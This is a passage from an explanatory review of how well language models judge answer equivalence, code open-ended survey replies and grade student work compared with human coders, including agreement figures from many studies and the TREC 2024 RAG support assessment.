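The same two answers can therefore match or not, depending on which one is the reference.

Bulian and colleagues had people apply the rule to answers that computer programs had given to questions about Wikipedia passages. Raters first said whether the new answer was completely different from the reference answer. If it wasn't, they said whether it would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference did. The instructions avoided the word "equivalent", which people might have interpreted in different ways, and raters were less confused when the question spelled out the details. The team collected 23,260 ratings. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that a program requiring an exact match with the reference would have rejected. Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84.

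The team then trained a small language model on these ratings to do the matching. Current models can do it from instructions alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reference answer helps, using difficult mathematics problems for which a rule-based program could establish the correct marks. With the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with those marks almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa. Without the reference answer, it scored 0.72. A far smaller model with the reference answer scored 0.97.

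Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking the answer directly. Chandak and colleagues point out that if a question asks for any network that contains a loop, it is simpler to look for a loop than to work out whether the network is the same as the one in the answer key. Opinion surveys have a more basic problem, since a question like "What could you not live without?" has no correct answer to use as the reference.

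### From pairs to groups

Survey researchers usually want groups of matching answers rather than pairs, so they can count how many people gave each answer. Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical, because *n* answers make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 answers.

The pairwise verdicts may also be impossible to turn into consistent groups. Groups only work if equivalence carries over: when A matches B and B matches C, A must also match C. Suppose a model accepts "car" and "vehicle" as the same, and also "car" and "my Toyota", but rejects "vehicle" and "my Toyota" as too far apart. Each verdict is reasonable, but no set of groups respects all three. The result depends on the rule for combining them:

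| Rule | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Join every pair that matches | car + vehicle + my Toyota |
| Require every member of a group to match every other | car + vehicle, and my Toyota alone; or car + my Toyota, and vehicle alone |
| Compare each answer with the first member of each group, starting from "car" | car + vehicle + my Toyota |
| The same, starting from "vehicle" | vehicle + car, and my Toyota alone |
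| The same, starting from "my Toyota" | my Toyota + car, and vehicle alone |

Joining every matching pair can put answers with different meanings in the same group. If "my bike" matches "vehicle", "vehicle" matches "car", and "car" matches "my Toyota", all four end up together. Requiring every member of a group to match every other member avoids this, but the choice of whether to put "car" with "vehicle" or with "my Toyota" is then arbitrary. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group takes far fewer comparisons, but the groups can then change with the order of the responses.

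Under strict logic, if answers A and B entail each other, and B and C entail each other, then A and C do too. In practice, programs estimate entailment with a score and a cut-off such as 0.75. A and B can score just above the cut-off, as can B and C, while A and C score below it.

Another option is to give the model the whole list of answers and ask it to sort them into groups. Each answer then belongs to one group, but the model may group one list more finely than another. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect medical answers from AI models, used GPT-5-mini this way. Its prompt allowed the model to group answers that shared a core clinical idea, such as the same drug or drug class, even if their level of detail differed.

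*Calibrated?* acknowledges that a list can have several valid groupings, and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. That is enough for a single list, but comparing lists also requires grouping each at the same level of detail. Otherwise, a change in grouping will look like a change in the model's certainty.

The safest solution for a survey is to set the level of detail before grouping any answers. If the codebook defines a category as "any motor vehicle" or "cars only", the annotator compares each answer with a category instead of with another answer, and the verdicts can no longer conflict in this way.

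### How the pairs were chosen

The highest agreement figures come from tests with few difficult cases. Faghih and colleagues had five people check 1,072 pairs of question wordings, with one judgement per pair. The people agreed with the automatic filters on 96.9% of the pairs from a set of factual questions, 97.7% from a set of arithmetic problems and 98.0% from a set of questions about common misconceptions. They disagreed on about 28 pairs in total.

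The filters had already approved these pairs, so the test measures the filters' precision but not their recall. The pairs also came from a model told to preserve the meaning, so many would probably have passed without any filter. If 95% of the original rewordings were good, approving everything would have produced 95% agreement.

The check in *Calibrated?* has a similar limitation. The researchers read 50 of GPT-5-mini's groups to see whether the answers in each belonged together. This can reveal a group that mixes two meanings, but not a meaning split across two groups. A survey researcher needs to look for both errors, because separating "car" from "automobile" makes a popular answer look less common than it is.

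*SanSi* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on cases where the right grade was obvious. The model graded answers as correct, partial, hedged (several guesses, one of them right) or wrong. It accepted all 9,144 answers that were identical to the reference and rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had paired with a different question. These checks rule out gross failures, but a program that compares characters would also pass the first one. They don't show whether the model draws the line between "correct" and "partial" where a person would.

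Tests on ordinary samples of short answers give somewhat lower figures. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, at least two people marked each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2 as correct or incorrect, using the reference answer. The model judge, Qwen3-32B, matched their final marks on all but 22 answers (92.67% agreement). It agreed with the stronger GPT-5.4 92.8% of the time. Switching to GPT-5.4 would change about 7% of the labels, but this figure alone doesn't show how many of the changes would be improvements.

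*CIPHER* (2026), which tests reasoning across anonymised records, reports an overall kappa of 0.91 between its judge and people, and 0.88 to 0.93 in each of three subject areas. The judge's instructions covered some common disputes: it had to accept differences in wording, order and formatting, and reject any answer with the wrong quantities.

### Yes-or-no labels and finer scales

A judge can look much worse simply because it has more labels to choose from. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* had a model count how many of five replies meant the same as one of them. Two experts independently scored a sample of these lists and then settled their differences. The paper reports the 66% exact agreement mentioned in the first section, along with an average error of 0.49 points and a weighted kappa of 0.79.

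Each count combines four comparisons, since one reply always matches itself. If each comparison were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. So the low exact agreement is compatible with a judge that is nearly as accurate on single pairs as the one in *AMA-Bench*. The weighted kappa is fairly high because it penalises a two-point error four times as heavily as a one-point error, and few scores were off by more than one point.

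*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows how misleading comparing such figures can be. Five experts and a model judge assessed scientific laws that other models had proposed. On whether a law was memorised, the judge matched the experts' combined label 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. On a five-level score for the law's structure, exact agreement was lower, at 66.7%, but the weighted kappa was higher, at 0.84. All but two of the 135 structure scores were within one level of the experts'.

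Partial matches cause much of the disagreement on finer scales. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a test of question answering about a single author's writings, one person and a model each scored 200 answers from 0 to 3. They differed mainly over whether a partly correct answer deserved 1 or 2. When the scale was reduced to correct or incorrect, they agreed on 82% of answers, so partial credit didn't explain all of the disagreement.

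Better instructions can help with partial matches. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to match items in doctors' consultation templates with items that other models had written. In the first round, clinicians rated 77.1% of the matches as perfect, 1.2% as completely wrong and the remaining 22% or so as somewhere in between. After the team improved the prompt, three clinicians fully agreed with 94.1% of the matches, partly agreed with 4.6% and disagreed with 1.3%. Nearly all the improvement came from matches that had previously been only partly right, as the share of outright errors hardly changed.

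The clinicians judged matches that o3 had already made, so these results come from visible-label review. They also checked 56 items that o3 had left unmatched and found one match it had missed.

### Interpretive answers

Agreement drops further when the texts contain opinions or interpretations. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of comments, each comment about 140 words long. Mathematics teachers and AI models wrote the first set, describing what pupils understood in a lesson, and English teachers and models wrote the second, giving feedback on pupils' essays. Two teachers might recommend the same revision in completely different words, or different revisions in similar words.

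People find it hard to rate the similarity of such texts on a fixed scale, so Nam and colleagues showed experts three comments at a time and asked which was the odd one out. This avoids part of the level-of-detail problem. Given "car", "my Toyota" and "photo albums", people can pick out the albums without deciding whether a car and a Toyota are the same. But the method only ranks pairs by similarity, so a researcher who needs groups still has to choose how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

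The experts made 640 such choices about the mathematics comments and 458 about the essay feedback, and rated how hard each one was. For the mathematics comments, GPT-4.1 picked the same odd one out as most experts in 70.6% of the easy cases and 44.1% of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 71.4% and 39.7%. Guessing would give 33%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Nam and colleagues concluded that the models could help decide what people should look at first, but couldn't replace expert review.

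The form of the question also affected how closely the models matched the experts. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tried three prompts and compared the resulting similarity rankings with the experts'. For the mathematics comments, GPT-4.1's rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the experts' when it answered yes or no, 0.56 when it gave a score between 0 and 1, and 0.68 when it chose the odd one out. Repeated samples of the experts' own choices produced rankings with a correlation of 0.81, which is a more realistic target than 1. Background information about the lesson or essay often made the models' results worse, although the experts found it useful.

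Disagreement among experts can also be informative. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 models the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam, with the same grading rules and model answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. On the disputed answers, two examiners favoured one reading of the rules and the third favoured another. Most models' grades matched the majority reading, and no model consistently matched the minority one. A researcher who replaced the examiners with several models would have seen good agreement and missed the dispute.

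### Strict and lenient judges

Errors that mostly go in one direction have different effects from errors that balance out. A judge that is too strict separates answers that mean the same, which produces too many groups and makes common answers look rarer than they are, while one that is too lenient merges answers that differ in meaning.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, checked how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded free-text answers to mathematics and medical questions. Four people labelled 48 answers without seeing the model's grades. The researchers set aside ten answers that a length limit had cut off and three that divided the annotators evenly. On the remaining 35, the model agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Pairs of annotators agreed slightly less often, 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63.

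When the model differed from the majority, it almost always marked wrong an answer that people had marked right. But with 82.9% agreement across 35 cases, there were only six disagreements. If five of the six went the same way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The sample is also too small to estimate the agreement rate precisely, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 92%.

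*Beyond Case Law* provides stronger evidence of strictness, since its model grader wrongly rejected twelve times as many answers as it wrongly accepted. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which covers Brazilian university entrance exams, two people and a model called Sabiá decided whether answers met each point of a marking scheme, 200 decisions in all. The people agreed with each other on 94.5% of the decisions, and Sabiá agreed with one of them on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Unlike the grader in *Beyond Case Law*, Sabiá most often erred by accepting something that the people had rejected.

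Models therefore don't all err in the same direction, whether too strict or too lenient, so each project has to check its own judge. Gupta and colleagues argue that a consistent bias matters little in their study because it affects both of the conditions they compare. *BLUEX v2* considers mild leniency acceptable for ranking models. Neither argument helps a researcher who wants to report what percentage of people gave a particular answer, because the bias directly distorts that percentage.

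### Recurring errors

Most of the following examples come from Bulian and colleagues, and the cat and dog example comes from Xu and colleagues. Both groups chose their examples to show where counting shared words gives the wrong result, but a model or a human reviewer has to get the same distinctions right.

| Difficulty | Example | Can the second replace the first? |
|---|---|---|
| Different units | "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" | Yes |
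| A missing qualifier | "every June" and "June" | No |
| Similar words, different claim | "NP is not equal to co-NP" and "P is not equal to NP" | No |
| Reversed roles | "The cat chases the dog" and "The dog chases the cat" | No |
| Words that the question supplies | Which teachers are retiring? "secondary school teachers" and "secondary school" | Yes |
| A figure of speech | "women" and "Queen Bees", in a passage that uses one for the other | Yes |
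| Useful extra detail | "HIV/AIDS" and "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" | Yes |

Two of these examples make sense only when read with the question or the passage. Sending a model only the answers, to save money or simplify the prompt, makes such errors more likely.

Writing style is another source of error. Nam and colleagues took the two comments that the older similarity programs had scored as least alike and rewrote them more formally without changing their content. Those programs' similarity scores rose by between 17% and 82%, while GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. For this one pair, the language models were much less sensitive to style.

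Sometimes a question has more than one reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives the example of a conversation about the history of Silesia in which someone asks, "What other state ruled it?" Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all correct, depending on which period the person means. These answers don't mean the same thing, but a judge given only one as its reference would mark the other two wrong.

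Unfinished answers may have no correct label. On the ten answers that the length limit cut off, Gupta and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of just 0.14. Survey respondents also stop halfway through sentences, so a codebook needs a rule for unfinished answers. Without one, a reviewer who changes the model's label may only be replacing one guess with another.

### Who wrote the answers

Few of these tests used answers that people had written.

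| Study | Who wrote the texts | Label | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | A model, rewording existing questions | Same or different | 96.9–98.0% |
| *AMA-Bench* | A model | Correct or incorrect | 92.67% |
| *CIPHER* | Models | Accept or reject | Kappa 0.91 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Models | Three categories | 82.9%, kappa 0.70 |
| *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* | Models | Matching replies out of five | 66% exact, weighted kappa 0.79 |
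| *Asking the Right Questions* | Doctors on one side, models on the other | Full, partial or no match | 94.1% full agreement |
| Nam and colleagues, mathematics comments | Mostly teachers | Odd one out of three | 70.6% on easy cases, 44.1% on hard ones |

The study with the most human writing also has the lowest agreement, but this doesn't show that human writing is harder to judge, because the study also used long, interpretive texts and older models than some of those in other studies. Nam and colleagues suggest testing whether models judge human and machine-written texts differently. No study in the table varies who wrote the answers while holding the topic, length and label constant.

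Researchers already use models to group survey answers. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a platform that produced six groups from 52 responses about a career workshop and nine from 41 responses about a university curriculum. The curriculum survey may have drawn more varied opinions, or the model may have divided its answers more finely. Researchers can't tell which from the number of groups alone, but they could find out by having people sort a sample of the same answers without seeing the model's groups.

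## Classifying survey replies and students' explanations

Most survey researchers give the model a fixed list of categories and ask which one a reply belongs in, so the task doesn't require judging whether two replies mean the same thing. In an early test, Mellon and colleagues (2024) had several models sort answers to a British Election Study question about the most important issue facing the country, using 50 categories. Anthropic's Claude models came closest to a trained human coder, followed by GPT-4, while Llama and PaLM did much worse. In *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) consider this an easy case, because the replies were in English and about political issues that are probably common in the models' training data, and they test a harder one.

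### Why Germans take part in a survey

The GESIS Panel, a long-running German survey, asks its members once a year for their three most important reasons for taking part. Von der Heyde and colleagues used 5,072 of these replies. Two survey researchers had independently sorted them into 22 categories, with a kappa of 0.91, and a senior colleague had resolved their disagreements.

The team compared GPT-4o with two smaller models that researchers can run on their own computers, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. They tested each model with three versions of the prompt: one with only the category names, one that added definitions, and one that gave an example reply for each category. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on 4,048 of the hand-coded replies, then used it to classify the other 1,024.

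The main measure was macro F1. An F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all categories, so a category with 20 replies counts as much as one with 1,000. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 with all three prompts. Examples raised the scores of the two smaller models by 0.18, but both still scored well below GPT-4o. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score from 0.71 to 0.87, the only result the team considered satisfactory.

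Most of that improvement came from replies with little or no content. The human coders had put "don't know", "xxx" and blank replies under "no reason". Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no category to more than 60% of these replies. The models' F1 scores were around 0.9 for common, concrete reasons such as the payment, interest and fun, but between 0.02 and 0.3 for "no reason" and "other". These two catch-all categories were among the five largest, so the models made them look much rarer than they were. After fine-tuning, the share of replies in each category matched the human coding.

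The models' main problem was therefore a coding convention (a reply that says nothing still gets a category) more than the German language. Von der Heyde and colleagues suggest that a more explicit instruction might have helped. Writing one would take much less work than hand-coding 4,000 replies. With that many hand-coded replies, a researcher can also use older methods. A conventional classifier trained on about 5,000 replies from the same survey reached a median F1 of 0.83 across categories, compared with 0.72 for the best language model without fine-tuning and 0.88 for the fine-tuned one.

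### Newer models and student coders

The models in the German study date from 2024. In early 2026, Hudde and Taflinger tested eight newer models on replies from 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 (*A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, 2026). The survey asked them why they would or wouldn't be willing to date a supporter of a particular party, usually the one they opposed. Half the replies had 11 words or fewer. The codebook had 15 codes in four broad groups: unwilling, willing, "it depends" and other.

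The two researchers agreed on a reference label for every reply. Two master's students and the models then coded the replies using the same two pages of instructions. The students' kappas with the reference labels were 0.65 and 0.66. Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.72 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.71. Two of the less advanced models, GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, did considerably worse than the students. When the researchers added 200 hand-coded replies to the prompt, every model except GPT-5 nano improved. Without those examples, coding the whole survey cost between $0.02 and $1.70, depending on the model.

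These kappas measure how closely a coder agrees with the two researchers who wrote the codebook. On 44% of the replies, at least one student chose a different code from the researchers, and on 17% both did. The models also did worse on these replies. Some of them may have no clearly correct label, in which case a higher kappa partly reflects a closer match to the researchers' preferences.

Human labels can also be inconsistent. In *Scalable and consistent few-shot classification of survey responses using text embeddings*, Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,899 replies in which physics students explained why repeated measurements vary. Two people had coded 40 of the replies separately, with a kappa of 0.85, and one person then coded most of the rest. Mjaaland and colleagues used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar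 meanings. They found 669 replies that were nearly identical to another reply with a different code. For example, "Distance between the slit and the screen" and "The distance from the slit to the screen" had different codes.

After reviewing these cases, the original coders changed 153 labels, about 5% of the total. If those 153 labels were all wrong, even a perfect classifier would have scored no higher than 95% against the original coding.

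People agree less when they also have to invent the categories. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), human coders and GPT-5 grouped survey replies without a codebook. On the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similar two groupings are after correcting for chance, the human coders' groupings scored 0.68 against one another and 0.61 against GPT-5's. GPT-5's groupings scored 0.76 against one another.

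Reviewing the list of categories before coding can prevent some of these differences. In *An AI-powered research assistant in the lab*, Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to propose categories for 3,183 personal goals described by people in Colombia. It suggested 11, including separate ones for learning languages and for education. Human and model reviewers flagged these as overlapping, and the team cut the list to nine.

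### What makes people's answers hard

The replies below come from three of the surveys: the German panel, the dating study and the Texas education poll from the first section. The human coders could see the question and the codebook, and several of the replies would make no sense without the question.

| Reply | Difficulty | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| "xxx" | No content | No reason |
| "Not my kink!" | Very short and figurative | Unwilling to date, other reason |
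| "They don't believe in healthcare, gun control" | Relies on the question for context | Unwilling to date, different values |
| "I would date a republican", but only one with common sense | A condition reverses the first impression | It depends |
| "It be divided it going to be agreement if say something wrong" | Garbled | Unclear |
| "Class size, quality of teachers, quality of electives" | Three ideas | Three separate codes |
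| "Jesus Christ" (asked what is going well in local schools) | Could be an exclamation or an answer | Other |

Ordinary misspellings such as "wouldnt" rarely hide the meaning. They matter more in a reply of one or two words, where nothing else can show which word the person meant.

Language models often classify short replies more accurately than long ones. *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models* used replies from the UC Berkeley Social Networks Study and found that accuracy was 7–11% higher for replies under 50 characters. The models had more trouble with stories, implied meanings and replies that gave several reasons. Short replies are easy to classify when they name one concrete thing, such as "new job", but not when the reader has to guess what the person was referring to.

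The Texas poll shows how irony and negative replies can mislead a model. In Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Claude Opus 4 coded replies about what was going well in local schools. Some people answered with complaints, and the model coded one of these, "I think Texas public schools are declining", as a positive attitude. When another person said that schools were doing a great job "despite lack of funding", the model listed funding among the things going well.

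With a list of 45 categories, the model's codes differed from the human codes on 823 of the 1,166 replies (71%). This count is strict, because a single extra or missing code makes a reply a mismatch. Langer Research also mentions two 2025 conference talks in which other firms reported that models matched human coding about 75% of the time.

In the Texas poll, the model may have made some errors by putting marks in the wrong column or row rather than by misreading replies. It coded "sports" as food and "access to meals" as sports, and the firm had uploaded all the replies as a spreadsheet and asked for a new one with a column for each category. Hudde and Taflinger had a related problem when they sent 50 replies at once and sometimes got only 47 codes back. If a researcher doesn't notice the gap, the remaining codes can end up beside the wrong replies. They therefore sent ten replies at a time,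 which caused no such errors.

Rare categories are difficult even for an accurate model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies belong in a category, and the model finds all 20 but also puts 2% of the other 980 there. About half the replies it puts in the category won't belong there, even though it classified 98% of all the replies correctly. In the German study, performance tended to fall as categories became rarer.

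A category such as "other" has a different problem, because its members have nothing in common except that they don't fit elsewhere. Mjaaland and colleagues sorted each reply by comparing it with typical examples of each category instead of using definitions. Their kappas were between 0.74 and 0.83 without the replies that people had coded as "other", and between 0.38 and 0.46 with them. The models in the German study also did badly on the catch-all categories, even when the prompt defined them.

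### Too many categories per reply

When a reply can belong in several categories, models tend to assign too many. Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, compared eight models with human annotators on 3,200 replies from the same Berkeley study, covering over 19,000 coding decisions. The models matched the annotators' agreed labels on 82–97% of the decisions, depending on the category. But they assigned 67% more categories per reply than people did, especially in categories that required interpretation.

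A model can agree with people on most decisions and still assign far too many categories, because most decisions are an easy "no". Suppose people code 100 replies on six categories each, making 600 decisions, and say "yes" 120 times. A model that finds all 120 and wrongly adds 80 more has assigned 67% more categories than people did, yet it agrees with them on 520 of the 600 decisions, or 87%.

Models agreed with people more often on single decisions than on whole replies. Even the best model chose exactly the same set of categories as people for fewer than 60% of the replies. Each reply needed about six decisions on average, and one mistake was enough to make the sets differ.

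Soria (2026), in *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding*, tested 21 models on four survey questions and found that all assigned too many categories. Precision was 40 to 50 percentage points lower than recall. A model's count of replies in a category equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so with a recall of 90% and a precision of 45%, for example, the category would look twice as common as it is.

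Simple remedies worked best: detailed definitions that state what to exclude as well as what to include, an "other" category, and a rule that a category counts only if several models all assign it. More elaborate prompting gave no reliable benefit. Langer Research gave its model only the category names, and the model also assigned too many categories, averaging 1.5 per reply compared with 1.2 for people.

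### When errors change the comparison between groups

Researchers often code replies to compare groups, such as older and younger people. A model that assigns a code too often can distort the comparison, even if it makes this error at the same rate in both groups. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another really give a certain reason, and the model wrongly adds it to 10% of the remaining replies in each group. The coded shares are then 19% and 28%, so the second group seems only about one and a half times as likely to give the reason, instead of twice as likely.

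Errors that are more common in one group can do more damage than errors spread evenly across groups. In an invented survey, 500 younger and 500 older people explain why they moved house, and 20% of each group mention family. The older people write longer replies, so the model has more chances to mark family as a reason when the writer didn't mean it as one.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Mention family, according to people | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
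| Wrongly added by the model | 8 | 48 |
| Mention family, according to the model | 108 (21.6%) | 148 (29.6%) |
| Agreement between the model and people | 98.4% | 90.4% |

The model's labels create a difference of eight percentage points between two groups that don't differ, and that difference would be statistically significant on the usual test. Overall agreement is 94.4%, which most researchers would be happy to report, but calculating agreement separately for each group would reveal the problem.

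Soria found signs of this in real data. The models agreed less with people on replies from some demographic groups, and the length, clarity and unusualness of the replies explained only part of the gap. The best models matched the direction of about 80% of the differences between groups in the human labels. Some of the other 20% may be differences so small that their direction could easily have been different, but a researcher with only the model's labels can't tell which findings are in that 20%.

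Human and model coding agreed better on how common the categories were overall, and Soria found a correlation of 0.75 between their rankings. Agreement was also stronger on concrete questions, such as why people had moved or how they made friends. *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models*, the earlier study of the Berkeley data, found that coding by some models led to different conclusions from human coding, even though accuracy differed little between demographic groups.

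Hudde and Taflinger found a more reassuring result when they tested whether the codes predicted people's behaviour. The same respondents had rated fictional dating profiles in an experiment, and some profiles gave the person's party. Among the 1,060 respondents who supported or leaned towards a party, those coded as unwilling to date across party lines were much less interested in profiles of people who supported an opposing party. Those coded as "it depends" were somewhat less interested, and the rest were only slightly less interested. The estimates were almost identical whether researchers, students or models assigned the codes, even for models with only average accuracy.

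This analysis was less strict than Soria's. It used only the four broad groups, so confusing two reasons for being unwilling didn't affect the result. Each reply could also belong in only one broad group, which ruled out the over-assignment that Soria found. The experiment didn't test whether the models would get the differences between, say, men and women right. The two results are compatible, and together suggest that model labels are safer for sorting people into a few broad groups than for comparing how often different kinds of people mention a particular theme.

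### Marking students' explanations

Teachers and education researchers use models in much the same way, but with a marking scheme instead of a codebook. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) asked over 1,100 university students to explain in writing their answers to three multiple-choice questions about energy and momentum. GPT-4o marked an answer as correct only if both the conclusion and the reasoning were right.

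The written answers revealed mistakes that multiple choice would have missed. One student correctly concluded that a steel block would move faster than a wooden one after a bullet hit it, but thought that momentum wasn't conserved in the collision with the wood. On the original test, that student would probably have chosen the correct option.

A human grader marked a random sample of 231 answers. Savage and Rebello report a 0–3% discrepancy between GPT-4o and the grader, but this is the difference in the percentage of students each marked as correct. It doesn't show how often they marked the same student differently. That rate can be estimated from the kappas if GPT-4o marked about the same share of answers correct in the sample as it did overall.

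| Question | Correct, according to GPT-4o | Correct, according to the grader | Kappa | Estimated share of answers marked differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 34% | 0.74 | 12% |
| 16 | 27% | 30% | 0.65 | 14% |
| 23 | 45% | 45% | 0.89 | 5% |

On question 16, the totals differ by three percentage points because errors in each direction largely cancelled out, but about one student in seven would have received a different mark. GPT-4o is therefore good enough for estimating how many students in a large class understand a topic, but less suitable for grading each student. Savage and Rebello used only one grader, so it isn't clear how often two people would have disagreed with each other.

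GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake, and the grader didn't check these categories. In one published example, a student wrote that solving the problem would require both the energy and momentum principles. In its comment, GPT-4o gave the student credit for naming both, but it filed the answer under "Omission of Energy Conservation". That category accounted for 37% of all answers to the question, so a teacher might spend a lesson on a mistake that some of those students hadn't made.

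*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could replace one human marker in a group. The study used 631 longer answers from German students of economics and medicine, each marked by two to five trained people. Most of the marking criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student reached a clear conclusion or named a likely diagnosis. The team tried 15 models that universities can run on their own computers, with many prompts, and measured how Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, changed when a model's marks replaced one person's. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 of 103 criteria.

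This is an optimistic estimate of what a teacher can expect. The team tried about 50 or more combinations of model and prompt on each task, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. A teacher who has to choose a model and a prompt before marking starts may not pick the best pair. The test also compares the model's marks with those of human markers who had not resolved their disagreements, so it can't show whether the model's marks are right.

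Another way to use several models is to accept a label when they all agree. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models separately coded 756 free-text survey replies from students, and the team accepted the 445 (58.9%) on which all three chose exactly the same codes. The team notes that this agreement shows the coding is consistent, but not that people would agree with the codes.

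### How often teachers change a suggested mark

In many schools and universities, a teacher sees the model's suggested mark before deciding the final one. Researchers have published few figures on how often teachers change the suggested mark, and the closest ones measure something slightly different. *CoGrader* (2025), which tested a tool for grading project reports, found that instructors changed an average of 64% of the model's suggested scores and comments for one type of criterion, but it doesn't report scores and comments separately.

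*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) reports a much lower overturn rate for written feedback without marks. Teachers changed 22% of the 1,349 pieces of feedback a model had drafted and sent the rest unchanged. The 117 teachers varied widely, however. Half edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, a quarter edited more than a third, and the most active tenth edited about two-thirds. With a different mix of teachers, the same model's overturn rate could have been several times higher or lower.

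Teachers also edit suggestions they consider correct. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants on a large undergraduate course generally found the model's suggestions accurate, but some added hints to make them more useful. One accepted a comment about an economics answer and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

Changes to comments are therefore a poor guide to changes to marks, and the rate for marks may be higher. Secondary school teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) valued the model's written comments more than its scores. Many found the scores inconsistent or not in line with the marking scheme, and often adjusted or ignored them. The study doesn't report a rate.

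*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared human marks with those of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 20 handwritten university exams. It reviewed every question on which the two differed by at least half a mark, which came to 19 questions across eight exams. The review overrode Claude Code's mark on seven of them, five times because Claude Code had given credit for keywords. On eight others, it changed the human mark to match Claude Code's, mostly because the student deserved partial credit. If the study had treated the original human marks as correct, it would have counted these eight as errors by the model. The review kept the human mark on one of the remaining questions and adjusted it for separate reasons on the other three.

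## Trained assessors with and without the model's label at TREC 2024

A teacher who accepts a suggested mark might have chosen the same mark anyway. To measure the influence of suggestions, researchers also need labels from people who didn't see them. In 2024, researchers collected labels made with and without suggestions at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation programme sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

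TREC gives research teams the same documents and the same search requests, called topics, and trained assessors judge what each team's system finds. Soboroff (2024) says in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks. They can't read every document, so they read the top results from each system, and TREC assumes the rest are irrelevant.

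### Whether a passage supports a sentence

One part of TREC 2024 tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer that cites them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, examined whether the cited passages supported the answers. They covered 45 systems and 36 topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. For each sentence in an answer, an assessor read the first passage it cited and chose one of three labels:

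- full support, if the passage backs everything in the sentence
- partial support, if the passage backs only some of it
- no support, if the passage backs none of it

GPT-4o chose from the same three labels. Models wrote the sentences, and the decision is similar to matching an answer against a reference.

The assessors worked without GPT-4o's label on 22 topics. On the other 14, they saw the label and could keep or change it. The last five rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and label totals that Thakur and colleagues published.

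| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56% | 72.1% |
| Assessor chose a lower level of support | 31% | 20% |
| Assessor chose a higher level of support | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4o chose "partial", assessor chose "none" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o chose "full", assessor chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |
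| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The assessors overturned 27.9% of GPT-4o's labels, or about 1,160, when they could see them, and chose a different label 44% of the time when they couldn't.

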